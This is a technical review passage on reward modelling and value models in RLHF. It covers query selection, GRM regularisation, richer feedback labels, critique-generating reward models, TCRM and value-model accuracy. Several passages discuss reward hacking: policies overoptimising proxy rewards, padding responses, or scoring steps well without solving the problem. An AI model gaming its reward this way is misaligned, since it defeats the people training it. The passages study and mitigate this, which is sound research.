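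*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which pairs of responses to label. Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each method selected two of them. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels. The reward model being trained was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano. To measure performance, the team used it to select the best of 100 responses and compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

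One method, infomax, picks the pair on which the predicted preferences vary most. It did well early on but later fell behind. Suppose the three models score another response, C, at −1, −4 and −1, and a fourth, D, at −4, −1 and −4. The predicted preferences vary more for C and D (variance 0.18) than for A and B (0.12), so infomax selects C and D. But all three models rate both responses well below A and B, so the label is unlikely to help find the best response.

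Double Thompson sampling avoids this waste. It draws a model at random and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different response. In the example, models 1 and 2 score B highest and model 3 scores A highest, so the method selects A and B for comparison. It matched the performance of random selection with 30,000 labels using only about a tenth as many. It also beat the best method that used a single reward model without uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) develops a theory based on a similar principle, in which queries target the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

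The ensemble's advantage came from predicting pairs of labels jointly, which it did much better than a single network. The two had similar loss on single comparisons. Joint predictions show whether the answer to one comparison would change the prediction for another, which is what makes a label informative.

Asghari and colleagues, from the same group, extended the approach to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their algorithm updates the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. It samples 16 responses per prompt and collects a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across 100 heads. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

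Using uncertainty to choose pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold saving in labels. The new algorithm also collected labels on responses from a policy that kept improving, while the baseline used only responses from the starting policy. A version that updated continuously but chose pairs at random also did much better than the baseline. The continuous updates may also explain why a rule like infomax worked here, since an improving policy produces fewer poor responses to waste labels on. The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving comes from extending fitted curves to a billion labels for the baseline, 5,000 times as many as it used.

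Each team simulated its annotators and used the same simulator to judge its final policies. A simulator can answer a difficult comparison as easily as a simple one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting queries only for their informativeness can produce questions that people find hard to answer. Some informative queries would still be easy. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A trial with human annotators would have to measure their time and errors as well as count labels.

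Eisenstein and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Gleave and Irving in 2022, that found no benefit from reward ensembles and suggested that a shared pretrained model was the cause. The later savings also came from heads on a shared network, so disagreement can still be useful despite shared pretraining. Choosing queries requires finding only some of the ambiguous pairs, whereas a policy in training can exploit any error that the ensemble misses.

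### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Choosing among ordinary samples may never uncover the responses a policy finds after thousands of updates. Adversarial training searches for these responses and adds them to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between reward models to guide this search. A policy can learn to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, such as B in the table. The first model can then train on comparisons in which those responses lose.

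This requires no new human labels if the low score is right. If it is wrong, the reward model learns to reject a good response, so it would be safer to have annotators check a sample. The search also can't find C, because all three models overrate it. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an annotator, a program that checks answers, or an edit that removes the padding.

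## What do auxiliary targets and richer feedback add to comparisons?

Reward training can use two sources of evidence from outside an ensemble. The network has learned a lot about language before reward training starts, and annotators who have read both responses usually know more about them than which is better. In tests on small models, preserving the network's language ability substantially reduced the number of labels needed. Richer numerical labels have added little so far. Written critiques look more promising, but how much they help depends on how the model trains on them.

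### A new head on old features

Developers turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer, the head that predicts the next token, with a scoring head whose weights start out random. Gradients reach the rest of the network through the scoring head, so the first updates push the network's features in partly random directions.

Suppose one unit in the pretrained network detects correct answers, with a weight of 1 for everyday questions and 1 for mathematics. The reward is the unit's output times the head's weight v. All the training pairs are everyday questions, and their labels imply a score gap of 2 between correct and incorrect answers. If only the head trains, v becomes 2, and the model also scores correct mathematical answers 2 points above incorrect ones. If all the weights train and v starts at −2, gradient descent with small steps ends with v at −2 and the unit's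 weight for everyday questions at −1. Their product is 2, which minimizes the training loss. But the weight for mathematics is still 1, because no training pair involved it, so the model scores correct mathematical answers 2 points below incorrect ones.

A starting weight of −2 is unrealistically large. With a starting weight of −0.5, v changes sign instead of the unit, and the model ranks mathematics correctly, though with a gap of 1.29 instead of 2.

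Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested this explanation, which comes from earlier theory by Kumar and colleagues, on preference data. After training on 8,000 comparisons, a model with only its head trained scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness whose prompts differ from the training data. A model with the whole network adapted scored 65.1%. The two did equally well on human judgements from MT-Bench, so the evidence of damage from adapting the whole network is weak. With 40,000 comparisons, adapting the whole network worked better on both tests.

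### Keeping the language modelling head

Yang and colleagues' remedy, GRM (short for generalizable reward model), keeps the original head and trains it alongside the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states. In the example above, reversing the unit's response to correctness would spoil the next-token predictions, so v would have to change instead. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss,

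where the reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and α is 0.01. The team tried three text losses, none of which needs new labels:

- The DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model.
- A second version drops the original model from the formula to save memory.
- The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) loss, −log σ(β log π(chosen)) with β = 0.1, only raises the probability π of the chosen response.

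For a response of normal length, log π is a large negative number, so the SFT loss is almost exactly −0.1 · log π. With α = 0.01, ordinary next-token prediction therefore gets a weight of about 0.001. This weight applies to a loss summed over all tokens, so the term can still be sizable next to the reward loss. A 300-token response with a loss of 1 per token adds 0.3, while the reward loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses. Raising α to 0.1 made results on unfamiliar data worse.

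The SFT version was the most reliable. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The comparisons came from the Unified-Feedback dataset.

| Comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
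| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On the two unfamiliar tests, GRM with 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model with 400,000. It also won on RewardBench with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model (78.3% against 76.3%). GRM's lead on RewardBench shrank from 10.1 points to 3.2 when both models had 400,000 comparisons.

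GRM also reduced overoptimisation. Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then ran PPO against them with no KL penalty. The gold score soon fell with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards.

Feature preservation may not be the whole explanation. In the same paper, a text loss on general pretraining text, which should protect the features at least as well, matched GRM at 400,000 comparisons but did worse at 40,000. The chosen responses seem to help in some other way, perhaps because the network learns what good answers to such prompts look like. The paper's derivation doesn't settle this. It starts from a reward model that trains against an adversarial policy and arrives at the DPO and SFT losses, but it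 then replaces the policy implied by the reward with a separate language head, so it motivates the method without providing a guarantee.

In the toy dataset, a text loss would help the network keep both features, points and length, but it wouldn't indicate which of them annotators care about.

### Controlled comparisons on one dataset

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists ten kinds of feedback, only four of which are comparisons or rankings. Testing the others fairly is difficult because datasets with different labels usually also have different prompts and responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by collecting several kinds of label on the same responses.

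Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label:

| Labels used | How the model learned | RewardBench |
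|---|---|---|
| Which is better | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Which is better, and by how much | Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Which is better, and by how much | Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Five ratings | Predicting the ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating | Predicting the rating | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness rating, then strength | Predicting the rating, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
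| Which is better | Writing the verdict | 90.0 |
| Which is better, and why | Writing the reasons, then the verdict | 88.1 |

The differences are small, and there is no figure for how much they vary between training runs. RewardBench is also a weak test at this level. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions put the answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after a heading. A reward model could learn to recognise the format.

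### Strength of preference

Let Δ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better. The two ways of using strength are

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(Δ).

For a pair whose scores already differ by 2, the losses are:

| Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
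| Better | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Much better | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.38 |

The margin loss requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair m times, so it gives strong preferences more weight without specifying the size of the gap.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the margin gained nothing and scaling gained 1.2 points. Other results for the margin are also weak. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on RewardBench, a margin raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy but lowered the Mistral model's. The Mistral model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.5% with 400,000 comparisons, and from 68.2% to 62.8% with 40,000. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with a margin, so its later decision to drop preference strength may reflect a weakness in that loss more than in the labels.

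Strength labels can't separate points from length in the toy dataset, because the gap in points equals the gap in length for every pair. Something similar happens with real data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained a model on English comparisons using the scaled loss. The model picked a concise correct answer over a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was verbose. For a model trained with the same loss on comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The choice of data affected length bias far more than strength labels are likely to.

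### Ratings by attribute

A rating model has one output per attribute, and its loss is the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. Ratings also give the scores a fixed zero point, which comparisons do not. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer to any prompt, so developers can discard every training example that scores below 3. They can't set such a cutoff with the scores from the best comparison-trained model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench responses.

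Ratings are coarse, though. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. This may be why the two kinds of label worked best together. Training the helpfulness model further on comparisons raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%, but only with the scaled loss. The plain comparison loss lowered it to 92.7%.

The model trained on helpfulness alone was 0.6 points more accurate than the model trained on all five attributes. Using several attributes also requires a rule for combining them, because a policy trains on one number. Suppose annotators rate the tight answer 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the padded answer 2 and 4. With equal weights, the padded answer scores higher, 6 to 5. With a weight of −0.5 on verbosity, the tight answer scores higher, 3.5 to 0. The ratings don't determine the weights, so somebody has to choose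 them or fit them to comparisons, and the right weight on verbosity depends on what the user asked for.

Models trained on ratings were among the best on RewardBench in 2024. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, has since fallen behind some models of its size, but those models differ from it in training data as well as labels.

### Learning to write reasons

A comment such as "the second answer makes two more correct points" specifies the feature that matters, which no number on the toy dataset can do. A model could still learn to produce that sentence whenever an answer is long, but it could not list the actual points without reading them.

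Generative reward models write a critique before their verdict. They need no new head, since the language modelling head produces both. The simplest way to train one is to have it imitate human justifications token by token. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for one trained to write only the verdict. They suggest that the model works out its own reasons more effectively than it learns from human explanations. The loss may also contribute, because it weights every token equally, so the verdict is a small part of what the model learns and most of the rest is one annotator's choice of words. Wang and colleagues had only about 6,600 pairs and caution that more data, or more structured comments, could change the result.

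Reinforcement learning can train a model to write critiques without imitating examples, by rewarding it when its verdict matches the label. The best generative models trained this way in *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best Bradley-Terry models scored 82.4% and 73.7%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the generative models started from a different language model that already reasoned before answering. An attempt to train a generative model from the Bradley-Terry models' starting point had failed. A generative judgement also takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score, which matters when a policy needs millions of scores.

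### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding only the verdict has another weakness, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model calls both factually correct and picks the better structured one. The human annotator picked the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors. Training on verdicts alone gives the model's mistaken critique full reward.

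Wang and colleagues report that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Among the models they name, the rate ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. Correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came from invalid reasoning, presumably because there are far more possible answers, which makes a correct guess less likely.

Guessing would produce numbers of this size. If a model finds a sound reason for its verdict on a share s of pairs and guesses at random on the rest, then (1 + s)/2 of its verdicts are correct, and (1 − s)/(1 + s) of the correct ones are guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were correct on 82% of pairs, so s would be 0.64 and 22% of its correct verdicts would be guesses.

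A language model extracts the main arguments from the human and generated critiques and calculates how well they overlap. On 49 critiques that the team checked by hand, this method correctly judged whether a critique was sound 92% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the human critiques, Gemini was right only 73% of the time. The method can count a good reason as flawed because the annotator wrote down a different one.

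### Rewarding the critique

Wang and colleagues turn this overlap into a training signal. The reward for each generated judgement is

- −1 if the format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique is not,
- 1 + λ if both are right,

where λ is at most 1. A critique counts as right if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.5. Suppose the annotator gave two main arguments. A model that lists three, including both of the annotator's, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.8 and it earns the bonus. A model that lists five and matches only one has an F1 of 0.29 and gets nothing extra. Rewarding recall alone would encourage the model to list every argument it can think of.

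Few datasets include human critiques, so the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the prompt, the two responses and the generated critique. It learned from the critiques in HelpSteer3 and supplied the bonus for the rest of the 164,000 training pairs. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than using no critiques, probably because the two parts of the data then had inconsistent rewards. MetaRM also had to keep training alongside the reward model, because a fixed version became less accurate as the generated critiques changed.

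The critique reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%, with gains on all seven. (The paper lists the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) Skywork-Reward, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, averaged 68.7% on the same tests, so generating critiques gave no advantage at this size. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter reward model. The critique reward lengthened each training step by 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

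The trained model also wrote flawed critiques less often, as measured by the same overlap metric used in its training, but this doesn't show whether its verdict depends on the critique. The model could produce a verdict first and then the reasons that people usually give. Similarly, an annotator who preferred a response on a hunch still has to fill in the justification box, and training would then teach the model to copy that rationalisation. A more direct test would be to edit out the feature that the critique names, as He and colleagues did with RewardExplainer.

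### Learning from an expert's critiques

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) considers tasks where expert judgement is good but scarce. A proxy reward model does most of the scoring, and an expert periodically critiques fresh samples so the proxy can be updated. Language models served as the experts in both tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research proposals and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Each proxy started as a copy of the model it would train.

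They first let the expert score every response during training, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured what share of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

| Proxy reward model | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy with a grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
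| Copy with a rubric | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Copy fine-tuned on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Same, with more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. For the toy dataset, a rubric might add 1 for each correct and relevant point and subtract 1 for every 100 words of padding. The tight answer would then score 4 and the padded one −2, without any further labels. Ye and Benton had the expert model write each rubric after seeing ten responses with its own grades and the proxy's. They put the rubrics in the proxy's prompt, so no weights changed. The rubrics helped Qwen considerably but did not help Haiku, perhaps because they contained little that was new to Haiku. Rewriting the rubrics as training progressed added little.

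The proxy was fine-tuned with ordinary next-token prediction on the expert's full written assessments, the kind of imitation that had failed in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It could have worked better here because the data had thousands of long critiques instead of one or two sentences per pair, a single expert wrote them all, and the proxy trained on the policy's latest responses. The proxy's agreement with the expert fell before it rose, so the method needs a few thousand critiques before it starts to help.

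The savings in the table are relative to an expert who scores every response, so any proxy reward model would show savings, including an ordinary one trained on comparisons. Another experiment tested whether the critiques helped by training Qwen's proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many samples as the largest critique run. The policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps of every update, much sooner than with the critique-trained proxy.

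In this test, the score-only proxy had a new scalar head, while the other proxy wrote out an assessment before scoring, so some of the difference in results could come from the head or the extra reasoning. GRM's results suggest a useful control, which is to train a scalar head alongside a language modelling loss on the critiques. A separate experiment does support the value of the critiques, since proxies that learned from them without the scores did as well as those that learned from both, recovering about 80% of the gain.

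Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and Opus, the expert that trained the proxy, also judged the final policy. Full recovery therefore means that Opus rated the results as highly as those from training where it did all the scoring. Critiques from human experts would probably be harder to learn from, because human experts disagree with one another more and write less consistently.

### The price of a richer label

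If a richer label takes c times as long as a plain one, it has to replace more than c plain labels to be worthwhile. For short comments, c may be low, because most of the work is reading. The average pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words. That takes about four minutes to read, before any fact-checking. Annotators then wrote 10 to 50 words, which might add a minute or two.

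Dealing with disagreement between annotators can take more work than the writing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators at first agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team therefore had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three closest judgements, and dropped pairs that were still disputed or averaged out to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88, partly because the filter removes disagreement by design. By a rough calculation, the 7,118 usable pairs required more than 30,000 judgements. Plain labels on 30,000 different pairs might have taught the model more, since new comparisons helped Gao and colleagues' reward models much more than repeated passes over old ones.

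Long critiques from human experts, by contrast, would take a lot of time to collect. Ye and Benton's fine-tuning runs with the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If an expert spent 20 minutes on each critique, the first batch alone would take 1,000 hours.

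## How can value models in RLHF learn from denser targets?

The policy usually receives a single score after the last token, however much an annotator writes about the response. A response has hundreds of tokens, and many of them made no difference to the score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which ones did, and PPO uses the value model for this. If the predicted reward is 0.5 before a token and 0.9 after it, the token gets credit for the 0.4 increase.

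The value model also has only the final score to learn from, unless developers give it better targets for unfinished responses. Targets from sampled continuations have improved training on mathematics, but they take a lot of computation. Repeating the final score at every token increases the number of targets much more than it increases the information in them. Many developers have dropped the value model, which works about as well when each update uses enough responses.

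### Monte Carlo and TD targets for four tokens

Suppose a policy names Australia's capital in four tokens. It always writes "The", "capital" and "is", then writes "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability. Canberra earns a reward of 1 and Sydney earns 0. The true value is 0.5 after each of the first three tokens, and only the last token affects the reward. The value model currently predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three tokens.

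A Monte Carlo target is the reward the response eventually received. A TD target is the value model's own prediction for the next prefix, or the reward at the last step.

| Prefix | Current prediction | Monte Carlo target | TD target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 1 or 0, average 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The capital | 0.4 | 1 or 0, average 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The capital is | 0.6 | 1 or 0, average 0.5 | 1 or 0, average 0.5 |

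The Monte Carlo targets are right on average, but each one is off by 0.5. The TD targets for the first two prefixes don't vary, but they are wrong by 0.1, and sampling more responses doesn't correct them. They improve only after the prediction for the third prefix has moved towards 0.5, so the correction travels back one token at a time.

PPO normally mixes the two using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), where a parameter λ runs from 0 (pure TD) to 1 (pure Monte Carlo). The target for the first prefix is

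(1 − λ) · 0.4 + (1 − λ)λ · 0.6 + λ² · reward.

With λ = 0.5, this target averages 0.475. Its standard deviation is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for the Monte Carlo target. The reward's weight in the target shrinks with every token between the prefix and the end. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, that weight is only 0.6% for a prefix 100 tokens from the end.

### Temporally coherent reward modelling

PPO's value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, since both turn text into a number. But the Bradley-Terry loss trains only the reward model's score at the last token and puts no direct constraint on the outputs it produces at earlier tokens. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, had reward models pick the better of two responses after reading only the first half of each. Ordinary reward models were right 48–60% of the time, compared with 84–94% on full responses.

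Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), trains the score of each prefix towards the average final score of responses that begin that way. If such responses end at 3 half the time and at −1 the other half, the prefix should score 1. This is the definition of a value function when the only reward comes at the end, with the reward model's own final score as the reward. Training adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

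lookahead loss = sum over prefixes of (r(prefix) − r(full response))²

smoothness loss = sum over prefixes of (r(prefix) − r(prefix plus next token))²

Training holds the second score in each bracket fixed as a target and updates only the first. The lookahead loss therefore uses Monte Carlo targets, and the smoothness loss uses TD targets. The mean minimises expected squared error, so the lookahead loss is lowest when each prefix has the right score. Solving the smoothness loss backwards from the last token gives the same scores. If training also updated the target, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

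Neither term needs new labels or changes to the network. The main experiments gave lookahead a weight of 0.01 and smoothness a weight of 0.1. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Starting model | Full response, ordinary | Full response, TCRM | First half, ordinary | First half, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
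| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

TCRM greatly improved accuracy on half-finished responses, especially with larger models, but not on full ones. Putting too much weight on the extra terms reduced accuracy. With lookahead alone at a weight of 1, accuracy on full responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. Nikulkov writes that letting the final score move in the lookahead loss reduces accuracy faster, but the paper's tables show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 90.8% when the final score could move and 88.3% when it was fixed.

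TCRM's prefix scores still only approximate the average final score of responses that begin with that prefix. When a prefix scored high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the prefix scores varied too little. The average also depends on which model finishes the response. TCRM learns how responses in its training data tend to end, and a policy in training may finish the same prefix differently.

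Nikulkov used TCRM in PPO training of Llama 3.1 8B. One version used a frozen TCRM as both the reward model and the value model. This cut peak GPU memory from 75.1 to 54.8 GB and the time per step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model stayed about the same. Another version trained a small adapter on top of the TCRM to predict values, which saved as much memory but no time. In comparisons scored by a judge model, this version's responses won 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's won 34.3%, with no consistent winner in the rest.

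These runs used λ = 1, so the advantage of a token was the final score minus the score of the prefix. Any constant the reward model adds for a particular prompt cancels out. A value model used this way is only a baseline, and its errors add noise without changing the average update. So although the equal quality is good evidence that TCRM saves memory, it is weak evidence that its token-level credit is accurate.

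### Token rewards from minimal edits

TCRM has to infer which tokens matter from labels on whole responses, but an edit can mark them directly. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude-2 improve the rejected response in each pair with as few changes as possible. In their example, an edit replaces iron with aluminium in a list of the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust.

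Their reward model gives every token a reward and scores a response by averaging those rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares the edited response with the original. If the two have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those rewards cancel and only the changed tokens affect the loss. In practice, the rewards of unchanged tokens after an edit can change because their context is different.

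They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.5% for ordinary PPO, 51.2% with the edited data but one reward per response, and 51.6% with token rewards. Nearly all of the gain came from the edited data. The further 0.4 points are within the 1.8-point margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that token rewards improved the win rate. Claude may also favour the kind of change that Claude-2 makes. Token rewards halved the time PPO took to reach its best performance, from four hours to two.

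The method needs one generated edit per pair. The edited pairs replaced the original ones, so the number of comparisons stayed the same.

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward also matters more when each token gets its own reward. Adding 0.1 to every token's reward raises both responses' average rewards by 0.1 and leaves the loss unchanged. But PPO sums the rewards, so a 500-token response gains 50 points while a 200-token response gains 20. PPO can therefore favor longer responses because of a constant that the labels don't determine.

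### Labels for each reasoning step

In mathematics, a reasoning step is a more natural unit to label than a token. Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for each step in 2023, and their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 of them. A model trained on such labels is called a process reward model. A ten-step solution can receive up to ten labels instead of one, but the annotator has to follow the argument instead of checking the answer.

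Sampled continuations can replace the annotator if a program can check the final answer. The policy finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the share of correct answers becomes that step's label. For a ten-step solution, sampling nine continuations from the prompt and nine from the end of each of the first nine steps generates about as much text as 50 full solutions.

A human label records whether a step is correct, while a label estimated from continuations measures the policy's chance of success from that step. A correct step can have a low value if the policy is unlikely to complete the approach, and a wrong step can have a high value if the policy usually corrects the mistake.

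ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on step labels scored 56.5 (using PRM800K) and 73.5 out of 100. TCRM, which uses Llama 3.1 8B and was trained only on whether final answers were right, scored 44.9, higher than the 28.4 and 26.6 scored by two other Llama models of that size trained on step labels. The starting model and the quality of the labels evidently matter at least as much as having a label for each step. A TCRM trained on general preferences instead of mathematics scored 23.7.

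Step scores can serve as extra rewards or as values. Extra rewards change the objective, so the policy can learn to write steps that score well without reaching the answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues for values because a baseline doesn't change the objective on average, so training is robust to errors in the baseline. This is strictly true only at λ = 1. With a smaller λ, the value model's predictions partly replace the reward, and their errors bias the update.

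### How accurate are the value models in use?

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of PPO's value model while training DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. The team sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step and took the share that succeeded as the true value. Early in training, few of the value model's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, but the proportion rose to 65% as training went on. Errors were larger later in a response. When the team sampled five possible next steps, the value model rated the best one highest about as often as chance (20%) for most of training.

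The value models' explained variance, the usual diagnostic, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a good fit and so did not reveal a problem. A value model can probably score this high by recognising easy problems and promising responses, even if it cannot tell which step determined the outcome.

VinePPO discards the value model and estimates each step's value from nine continuations. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. An estimate from nine samples is a multiple of 1/9, so it cannot be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from steps where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

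Even with these rough estimates, VinePPO trained better policies than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on both of the team's mathematics datasets. Sampling made each update up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller. The rest of the algorithm was the same as PPO, so the gain over PPO came from the value estimates.

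### Why more targets can make predictions flatter

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the true value often jumps within a response while the value model's predictions stay almost level. They call this value flattening. Their PPO runs used Monte Carlo targets, so every token in a response had the same target, the final reward R. If the predictions are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

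average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions.

Suppose R is 1 and the predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The loss is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Four predictions of 0.5 would have a lower loss, 0.25, even if the rising sequence was correct.

Over enough responses, true values still minimise the loss, rather than flat predictions, because a correct rising sequence lowers the loss when it separates good prefixes from bad ones. But a long prefix rarely appears in more than one response, so the value model has little direct evidence of how other continuations would have turned out. Neighbouring prefixes also differ by only one token, and Li and colleagues found that they produce very similar gradients. Hundreds of targets in one response therefore provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

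Their remedy, SP³O, trains the value model at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

Training at up to eight positions worked about as well, but with 16 or 64 the results dropped towards those of ordinary PPO. The reason for these results is less certain. Three randomly placed positions gave only 36.6% on the smaller model, although random positions are usually far apart too. Li and colleagues report that the value model's error fell by 11–36%, but this is at the same three points in the response where SP³O trains the model.

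### Other repairs to the value model

PPO can fail completely on long reasoning if the value model is initialized from an ordinary reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that such a model gives lower scores to shorter prefixes because they look less complete. The predicted value therefore rises as the response goes on, even if the reasoning is poor. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has little effect on the advantages of early tokens, so the rising value makes those advantages positive. In their experiments, responses became much shorter soon after training started, and accuracy fell.

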